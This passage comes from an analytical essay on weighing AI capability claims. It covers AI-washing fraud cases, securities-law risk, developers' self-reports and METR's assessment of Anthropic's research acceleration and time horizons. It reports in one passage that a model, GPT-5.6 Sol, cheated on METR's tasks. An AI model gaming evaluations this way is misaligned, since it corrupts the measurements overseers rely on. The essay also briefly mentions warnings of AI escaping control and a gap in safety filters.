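| Presto, 2025 | Its AI replaced human order-takers at drive-through restaurants | Workers abroad entered most orders | SEC investigation | Order to stop, no fine |
| Nate, 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases | Almost none were automated | Press report | Founder charged |
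| iLearningEngines, 2026 | Customers paid for its AI platform | Nearly all the customers and revenue were invented | Short-seller's report | Two former executives charged |
| GenesisAI, 2026 | Revenue would reach as much as $250 million by 2024 | The forecasts had no reasonable basis | SEC investigation | Founder to pay about $109,000 |

Delphia, Global Predictions, Presto and GenesisAI settled without admitting the findings or allegations. The accusations against the executives of Nate and iLearningEngines have not been proved in court.

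The two investment advisers were the first to settle, in cases the SEC announced in March 2024 (SEC, 2024). According to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets "AI Washing" in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*, one of them, Delphia, admitted during a 2021 SEC examination that it didn't have the algorithm it had described. It corrected some documents, then made similar claims in a 2022 press release.

Presto's case is the most instructive because the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), quotes the company's internal messages. Presto told investors that its voice system had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Investors naturally took the rate to mean that the AI handled 95% of orders alone. In the first version of Presto's own system, software turned speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and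 India then typed in every order. One executive complained in January 2023 that investors weren't being told that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto had also called the technology its own when every unit it had installed ran on another company's system. It explained all this only in late 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. In August 2023 it was still claiming that the system handled more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*.

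Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million for a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. The Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* puts the true automation rate at "effectively zero percent" and alleges that Saniger hid the figure from most employees as a trade secret. Fortune (2025) noted that The Information had questioned the company's AI in 2022, three years before the charges.

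Testing the app might not have helped an investor. The government alleges that Saniger had investors' orders handled first so they would go smoothly, according to *The First Real Test*, a review of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

The largest case of 2026 is mostly about invented sales. iLearningEngines claimed revenue of $421 million for 2023 and was worth $1.4 billion when it listed its shares in April 2024, FindLaw reported. Prosecutors say its executives fabricated "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue, according to Reuters' *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud* (2026). The share price had shown no sign of a problem until August 2024, when Hindenburg Research, a short-seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), made a similar accusation. The shares then fell 54%, CFO Dive reported.

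Presto and Nate allegedly passed off human labour as automation, which is an old pattern in technology fraud. Quinn Emanuel compares such cases with Theranos, which ran most of its blood tests on modified commercial machines instead of its own device, and with Nikola, which filmed a prototype truck rolling downhill as if it were driving. In each case the customer or viewer saw a real result, but the advertised technology hadn't produced it. An analyst should ask how many people work behind the product, what they do, and whether the company's automation rate counts them.

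We can learn little about frontier capability from these frauds. At most sites, Presto's software needed people for every order, but a better model from another developer might not have needed them.

### Which statements carry legal risk

American securities law prohibits untrue statements of material fact, meaning facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. It also prohibits omissions that make a statement misleading. A company can therefore break the law while reporting a true number, as Presto did when it left out the workers abroad.

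The SEC doesn't always have to prove that anybody lied. The provision it used against Presto, for example, requires only negligence. But shareholders who sue for fraud generally have to show that managers knew a statement was false or were reckless about it. That is hard without access to internal documents, so a dismissed lawsuit is weak evidence that a company told the truth. The defence firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) announced on 27 March that a court had dismissed a shareholder suit over iLearningEngines, partly because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged such intent. Prosecutors unsealed their indictment three weeks later.

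Forecasts carry less legal risk than statements about the present. Under a 1995 law, shareholders can't win damages over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also can't win if they fail to prove that the speaker knew it was false. This safe harbour is why earnings calls usually begin with a warning about "forward-looking statements". It doesn't protect statements of present fact that accompany a forecast, such as the 60% figure in "Our AI already settles 60% of claims, and we expect it to halve our costs".

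The safe harbour also excludes forecasts made in a company's initial public offering and doesn't apply to cases brought by the SEC, such as the one against GenesisAI. The company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors for an online marketplace for AI models. The marketplace stayed in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. The complaint described in the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that the company should have known its revenue forecasts had no reasonable basis.

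Vague praise carries even less legal risk. American courts usually treat phrases such as "world-class AI" as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on, so a company with no working product can use them as safely as one with an excellent product.

Annual accounts get the most scrutiny because an outside auditor examines them, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the report that contains them. Nobody audits remarks on earnings calls, though false ones can still lead to charges. An audit confirms how much money came in, but not whether AI did the work, and auditors can be deceived. The SEC charged the former head of Kubient, an advertising company, with fraud and lying to auditors. Kubient had claimed that its AI fraud detector had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data, but the SEC alleged that it had analysed no actual data. The former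 head pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

Executives seem to speak more freely where the scrutiny is lighter. In one quarter of 2023, almost 40% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on their earnings calls but only 16% did in the corresponding filings, according to AlphaSense data in a press report posted on Slashdot. The remarks on the calls may still have been true, because filings concentrate on what already matters to the business and a company might be running trials too small to include. But if an executive calls AI transformative and the next filing barely mentions it, the effect on the business so far is probably small.

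### Ranking claims by what a lie would cost

Legal liability can make companies' AI claims more credible, because the penalty falls only on those whose claims are false. The effect depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of being caught. A company that sees a 10% chance of a $225,000 penalty, the amount Delphia paid, faces an expected cost of only $22,500. Presto received about $59 million from two share offerings while making its false statements, and the SEC didn't fine it, taking its poor finances into account. GenesisAI's founder agreed to pay about 2% of what the company had raised.

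The chance of being caught also seems low. Nearly 200 of the S&P 500 companies talked about AI in that quarter of 2023, but shareholders filed only seven AI-related class actions in the whole year. Cornerstone Research counted 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The SEC (2026) brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, which *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (WilmerHale, 2026) called a continued decline. But the risk may be rising for AI claims. The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (*SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, EconoTimes, 2026).

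Executives risk more than their companies do, because they can go to prison or be barred from running a listed company. Two thirds of the SEC's standalone cases that year included charges against at least one individual.

With these costs in mind, we can rank claims from cheap talk to costly signal:

| Kind of claim | Example | Cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Vague praise | Presto's "next-generation" technologies | Almost none |
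| Forecast with warnings | Procter & Gamble's plan to cut 20% to 30% of supply jobs by 2030 | Embarrassment years later |
| Figure the company defines for itself | Presto's 95% "non-intervention" rate | Some legal risk, but the definition offers an excuse |
| Specific fact in an official filing | Presto's claim to eliminate human order-taking | Clear legal risk |
| Audited sales | Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion | Legal risk for the company, its managers and its auditor |
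| Binding commitment | Anthropic's computing contracts that it can't cancel | The money itself |
| Result that anyone can check | The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude published in November 2026 | Immediate exposure |

The ranking measures how hard a claim is to fake, not whether it is true. Presto's claim about order-taking was false even though it appeared in five registration statements, which companies file when they offer shares. The more reliable kinds of claim also tend to be less specific about AI. Audited sales are good evidence that customers pay, but they don't show which tasks the models can do. A commitment to buy computing shows only what the buyer expects. The proof is unusual because it is both hard to fake and directly about capability.

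A claim deserves more trust if it hurts the speaker. Chegg's admission in 2023 that ChatGPT was affecting its growth preceded a 48% fall in its shares, so it had little reason to invent the problem. Even then, a company with weak results may prefer to blame a famous new technology than its own mistakes. (Explanations for layoffs involve similar motives, and David Shargel of the law firm Bracewell (2026) has warned that misleading ones can also bring trouble with regulators.)

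### Comparing talk with investment

After ChatGPT's release, talk about AI increased much faster than most companies could have changed their operations. Ning Jia and three colleagues studied 6,163 calls by 2,015 companies. The share of calls that mentioned generative AI rose from 0.34% in the third quarter of 2022 to 9.25% soon afterwards, according to Mirova's *Corporate Responses to Generative AI*.

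Using American data, researchers compared what companies said about AI in earnings calls with what they did, measured mainly by their hiring of AI specialists. Companies that hired more specialists went on to obtain more AI patents, and more valuable ones, but talk about AI didn't predict patents. The researchers found 246 cases between early 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company talked about AI and then hired no AI specialists for two years.

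Investors seem to have rewarded AI talk slightly at first and recognised real investment only later. Companies one standard deviation above average in AI talk gained an extra 0.2% in the three days around their earnings announcements, but within a year this had turned into a loss of 1.9%. AI hiring had no visible effect in those three days, but companies one standard deviation above average in hiring gained an extra 9.3% over the next twelve months.

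The 9.3% is suspiciously large. Hiring leaves public traces such as job advertisements, so investors could have bought these shares early, raising the price until the gain disappeared. The companies that hired AI specialists before 2022 probably included many successful technology companies whose shares rose for other reasons. The 0.2% is more believable, but too small to see in a single company's share price. If returns around earnings announcements have a standard deviation of 8%, a study needs about 12,500 independent announcements for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

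Other studies also find that talking up AI temporarily raises a company's valuation. *Speculation in the Age of AI* ranks companies by how prominent AI is in their calls and, separately, by their actual AI efforts. Companies that ranked higher for talk than for effort were overvalued for about three quarters. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese listed companies, found that industries with more AI-washing later produced fewer high-quality patents. The exaggeration may have drawn money away from research, or companies with little to invent may have exaggerated more.

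Executives' statements about AI can still be informative if they have some technical substance. *Research in Commotion* (Soto, 2025) measured how closely the language of earnings calls resembled that of leading AI research papers. Companies with closer matches had higher market values relative to the cost of replacing their assets. Imitating research vocabulary is harder than repeating "AI", but any company can hire someone who knows the vocabulary. If investors start rewarding it, executives will presumably learn to use it.

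Comparing a company's AI claims with its hiring can also make an honest company look dishonest. A retailer that gives all its staff a subscription to Claude may use a lot of AI without employing a single AI specialist. Companies usually buy AI this way. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that subscriptions, services and training made up 55% of planned AI spending at large companies and 64% at small ones. Some companies may also understate their AI use to avoid alerting competitors. An analyst should therefore count software spending and actual use as well as hiring and patents.

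### What finance chiefs say AI has done for productivity

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 senior financial executives, mostly finance chiefs, between November 2025 and January 2026. More than half worked at companies that had already invested in AI, but the median company spent only about $2,000 on it in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026.

The survey measured productivity in two ways. Executives estimated how much AI had raised output per worker, which gives the reported gain. They also estimated its effects on revenue and on the number of employees. Subtracting the second from the first gives an implied gain:

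Implied gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised a company's revenue by 1% and reduced its workforce by 0.5%, the implied gain would be 1.5%. The averages were:

| | Reported gain | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely explanation is delay. A team that develops a product faster in 2025 may not sell it until 2026, and better service may take time to win customers. The figures fit a one-year lag, since the implied gain expected for 2026 equals the gain reported for 2025. The two also roughly match within each of the four sectors studied. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, so the match shows only that their answers are consistent, not that the revenue arrived. These executives have predicted their companies' total sales well in the past, which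 is somewhat reassuring, though total sales are much easier to check than the part due to AI.

The executives may also have overstated the gains. They had little reason to deceive anyone in a survey, unlike on an earnings call, but people can sincerely misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 experiment by the testing organisation METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools were much weaker than today's, but the programmers' error shows that users' impressions can't replace measurement. Executives may be even more prone to this error, because they are further from the work and may have approved the spending themselves.

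A less obvious explanation is that competition may force companies to cut prices as AI lowers their costs, so output per worker can rise by 1.8% while revenue per worker rises by only 0.6%. In that case the reported gain is real and customers receive most of it. Another is that the question format may create part of the gap, because executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers converted to midpoints. A company with a 1.1% gain in output per worker and a 0.9% gain in revenue could be recorded as 3% and zero. Using the ends of the ranges instead of the midpoints gave similar results, but doing so doesn't remove the cutoff at 1%.

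If revenue was merely late, the companies that reported the largest productivity gains in 2025 should have pulled ahead of similar companies in revenue per employee by 2027. The gap between reported gains and revenue should persist if the executives were too optimistic. Until those data exist, an executive's estimate of a productivity gain is better evidence that staff find AI useful than of how much more they produce. Neither executives' estimates nor revenue per employee is strong evidence of frontier capability, since a company that spends $2,000 a year on AI has hardly tested what the best models can do.

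### How much of a price move one remark can explain

After an earnings call, commentators often pick out a remark about AI and credit it with the day's price move. Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago tested how much of such moves can be explained. They gave AI models nearly 2,000 earnings announcements from late 2025 and asked them to account for the share return on the day of each announcement, using only information available at the time. The test ran live, so the models couldn't have seen the outcomes during training.

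The usual yardstick, the difference between a company's earnings and analysts' forecasts, explains only about 5% of the variation in returns. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* reports that Koijen put the best result from decades of research at 8% and his team's at 20%, though the article also gives about 17% for the best models. The AI systems kept notes that people could read on what they learned, including that record profits or 20% growth often didn't move the share price because investors already expected them.

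Explaining 20% of the variation still leaves large errors. If returns on announcement days have a standard deviation of 8%, the typical error would be 7.7% with the standard measures and 7.2% with the best AI system. Even a system that has read the whole announcement can't account for most of an ordinary move, and a commentator who attributes the move to one sentence is claiming to explain far more than the system can. The American estimate for AI talk, an effect of 0.2% per standard deviation, would explain only about 0.06% of the variation in returns.

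These are averages, so a single remark can still matter a great deal, as Chegg's probably did. The 20% could also rise, because better systems may find more in the same text. But anyone who attributes a price move to a remark about AI should have evidence specific to that company.

Timing is the easiest evidence to get. Companies usually publish their results before the call begins, so if the shares had already fallen 10% before the call, nothing said on it caused that part of the fall. An analyst can then check whether the company changed its forecasts, and compare its share price move with those of companies that made similar remarks about AI in the same earnings season. If most of those companies' shares barely moved, something else in the results probably caused the fall.

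## Weighing what AI developers say about their own models

Presto and Klarna used AI models built by others, so outsiders could often test those models themselves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use their newest models for weeks or months before anyone else can. They know more about frontier capability than anybody, and they also gain the most from what others believe about it.

### Motives in both directions

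If developers always exaggerated, readers could simply discount what they said. But a developer often has reasons to play its models down as well:

| Audience | Reason to overstate | Reason to understate |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A higher price for new shares | Lawsuits over claims that turn out to be false |
| Customers | More sales | Companies may be afraid to let a powerful agent near their data |
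| Recruits | Researchers want to work on the best models | Some won't join a company they consider dangerous |
| Regulators | More say in writing the rules | Stricter rules, or a halt to the next model |
| Rivals | They may give up competing | They may copy whatever works |

The leading developers have also written safety policies that impose extra duties once their models reach certain capability thresholds, so a developer that admits to a capability may have to do more work before its next release. Knowing that a statement is self-interested doesn't tell us whether it overstates or understates what the model can do, so it's better to look for evidence an outsider can check.

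### Two mathematical announcements by OpenAI

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post.

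Searching the literature that well is useful, but it is a different ability from solving open problems. The correction also didn't show that AI couldn't do original mathematics, and in early 2026 AI systems began to solve Erdős problems for which nobody had found an earlier solution.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each item gets one of several colours, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A fast method from the 1990s can split any network into two groups with at least 87.8% of the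 maximum possible number of links between them, and the proof implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P equals NP.

OpenAI also published a version of the proof for Lean, the proof-checking program. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*.

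OpenAI had much the same motives in both cases, yet the second claim deserves belief. The likelihood ratio shows why. It would be only 1 for a company that announced every result, true or false. Now suppose that a false proof would get through Lean and its human readers one time in a thousand (an invented figure):

Probability of passing if the proof is right: 1; if it is wrong: 0.001.  
Likelihood ratio: 1 / 0.001 = 1,000.

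Someone who gave the claim a 1% chance beforehand should now give it 91%. The company's motives affect how many false claims it makes, but not whether a false proof passes the check.

Lean would not have caught the Erdős mistake, because the solutions GPT-5 found were presumably correct and the false claim was that they were new. Novelty was easy to establish for the Unique Games Conjecture because the problem was famous and specialists would have known of an earlier proof. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but that takes far less work than checking the proof.

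Outsiders still have only OpenAI's word that an AI found the proof. The shopping app Nate allegedly passed off human work as automation, but that seems less likely here, because the people who solved the problem would have had to give up the credit. A single proof doesn't show how many other problems the system tried and failed to solve, or what the attempts cost. It shows that the system can do work of this difficulty at least once, but not how reliably.

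Both announcements could be checked, and Bloom quickly refuted the first. Weil apparently believed what he was repeating and hadn't looked into it, and the risk of being exposed doesn't deter someone who is sincerely mistaken. It therefore makes sense to wait for the result of the check, even when a false claim would embarrass the company.

### A forecast about code

On 10 March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. Anthropic had released Claude Code two weeks earlier, so the forecast also advertised a product.

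The first deadline was therefore 10 September 2025. Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant, or whether to count everything an AI produced or only what programmers kept. If he meant software in general, the forecast was almost certainly wrong. A month after the forecast, Google put its own share at over 30% and Microsoft at 20% to 30%, and no published figure for the industry came near 90% by September. In October Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, which is a much narrower claim.

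Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Merged code is a sensible measure because it excludes suggestions that engineers rejected. But "large majority" could mean 75% or 95%, and the report came eleven months after Amodei's deadline for 90% and five months after his date for "essentially all". By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers, so Amodei was right about the direction and, for companies like his own, not far off on the date. Anyone who dismissed his forecast as salesmanship would have been badly surprised, as would an employer who took it literally and stopped hiring programmers that summer.

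The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If they still wrote as much by hand as before, AI would be writing the other seven eighths, or 87.5%, without having replaced any of the code that people used to write.

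Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, has tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding and the other half on work that must accompany it, such as planning and testing ideas. If coding became instantaneous and the other work took as long as before, they could finish twice as many projects, so they would produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase means either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code is less valuable. The second is quite plausible, because people try more ideas that don't work out when code is easier to produce. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

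### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the investigators neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so they relied on scores that Anthropic had recorded.

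METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test results into one score. METR obtained several estimates of how much faster the index was rising:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
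| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

To explain the 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Low earlier scores would exaggerate the later rise, so part of the doubling would not be real. Well-specified tasks are also ones that a computer can grade, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how far the finding applies to more complicated work.

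METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old rate. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

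Readers can't check most of what AI developers say about their own models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. These would be useful to a competitor, so the explanation is credible, but Anthropic could have given the same explanation if the evidence were embarrassing.

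A reader therefore has to rely more on METR's judgment than on Anthropic's word, which is still an improvement because METR sells no models and has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too crudely worded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the METR team had not expected much acceleration, so it was not confirming what it already believed.

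METR is not fully independent either, since it relies on developers for access. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could jeopardise its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that earlier review, which covered a different part of the August risk report. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. But if developers can block reviews they dislike, the published ones may be more favourable than a typical review, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

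### Can staff be ten times faster if progress only doubled?

Anthropic's staff informally say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, a much larger effect than METR's estimate. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the two figures may be compatible. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

The argument runs backwards from the doubling. Models improve because developers use more computing and because they find better methods. Suppose each accounted for half of past progress, and only the methods have sped up, by a factor of x. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing hasn't sped up, progress in methods grows with the square root of L, the speed-up in labour:

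2 = ½ × 1 + ½ × x, so x = 3  
3 = √L, so L = 9

Cotra's own range is 4 to 9. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about 10.

The result depends heavily on the first number. If progress is 1.4 times the old rate instead of 2, x is 1.8 and L is only 3.2, so staff would be overestimating their gain nearly fourfold. That would not be surprising, since the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment felt faster while working more slowly. An earlier survey suggested a fourfold gain, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how long people had spent answering it. Without such details, the staff's figures add little to METR's estimate.

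### Observed or expected progress

Anthropic's public statements about the acceleration changed considerably in under three months:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report: AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Early November | Anthropic's amended securities filing: it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
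| 5 November | METR: progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast |
| 10 November | Anthropic's further amended filing: it has met the threshold |

METR had also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but Brinsa reports that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

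The public wording was therefore defensible as a best guess. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might well imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not learn that Anthropic thought it could already have passed 2. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

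The number 2 matters because of that threshold. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI. In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

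Cotra thinks observed progress had already crossed the threshold. METR's findings make that plausible but don't establish it, because METR compared the past year with an average rate, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest stretch was 10% faster than the average, twice the average rate is only about 1.8 times the fastest.

A cynical reading is that the wording let Anthropic accept METR's conclusion in practice without conceding that its August report had been wrong, and that investors may like to hear that progress is about to accelerate. A kinder reading is that Anthropic took on the duties of its policy before it was sure they applied. Forecasts in an initial public offering lack the usual protection, so the company wasn't just choosing the legally safest phrase. On either reading, the filing is good evidence of what Anthropic's managers expected, but METR's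 assessment is the better source on how fast the models had already improved.

### Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. The decision brought the company much press coverage. OpenAI released the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have suspected ever since that developers warn about their products to make them sound powerful.

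The most persuasive reason to suspect that AI developers overrate their models is a selection effect, which can occur even if they are all sincere. Researchers hold a wide range of opinions about AI. Those who expect it to transform the world are the most likely to start a company to build it, and investors prefer founders with the largest ambitions. The people running AI companies would then tend to overrate AI however capable it really is, so their sincerity is not evidence that they are right.

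A developer's warning about AI can also make the same claim as its sales pitch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. When Amodei warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, he is also describing the technology his shareholders hope to own. In September he called on the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that his own company had roughly doubled its speed.

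Warnings, too, have often required little of the companies that give them. Clark reproduces a statement, backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, that society may need "the option to buy time". The statement also describes the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone, so its signatories could carry on as before. Anthropic later decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which was a sacrifice, though a much smaller one than stopping would be.

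Defenders of the developers can point to the prospectus. If talk of danger helped sell shares, a company should emphasise danger most when selling them. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic did add text about AI safety in its early November amendment. The August report also erred on the side of calm. A critic can answer that Anthropic alarms the public and reassures investors because the two audiences respond to different things. But if both alarm and calm count as marketing, no statement could count against the charge.

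Some of Anthropic's disclosures make the company look bad. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) recounts its revelation that August that filters meant to block chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company disclosed much of the report's contents voluntarily. Like Chegg's admission about ChatGPT, the disclosure about the filters was bad for business, so it is more credible than a boast.

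The best reply to the critics is that some of the warnings could be tested, and those held up. Employees of AI companies had said for months that AI was speeding up their research. METR's measurements support them, at least for well-specified tasks, so people who dismissed those statements as hype were wrong on that point. But METR did not find that faster research will end in disaster, or that AI will soon improve itself without human help. There are no measurements yet to check the developers' opinions against on those questions, and the critics' argument about who becomes the head of an AI company still applies to them.

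## Testing the signals against measured capability and combining them

METR needed Anthropic's internal data to judge how fast the company's research was moving, but anyone can follow published tests of the models. Three of these work well for checking the signals from prices and announcements: METR's time horizon, the capabilities index of the research organisation Epoch AI, and FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems.

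### METR's time horizon

The time horizon measures how long a task a model can finish by itself. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the AI takes. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve for each model:

p = 1 / [1 + (T / h)ᵇ]

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person T hours, and b measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks roughly that long, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

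METR published its latest measurement of AI capability on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

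A model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. The people who do METR's tasks come to them without background knowledge, like new hires, and most of the tasks have a clear goal that a computer can check. The November update added tasks that need more judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR staff judged none of the designs useful.

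Performance on everyday work may be further behind still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. METR-style estimates of the task length the same models could handle at 80% reliability were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those estimates were extrapolated from Epoch's index rather than measured by METR, and staff may set some tasks that nobody could complete. But these problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

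Long horizons are also hard to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used for most of 2026 take people 16 hours or more. METR warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating made the problem worse when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

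The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would mostly cancel in the ratios between horizons, which determine the growth rate.

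Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor needn't mean the same advance in capability, though. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Epoch's index and FrontierMath

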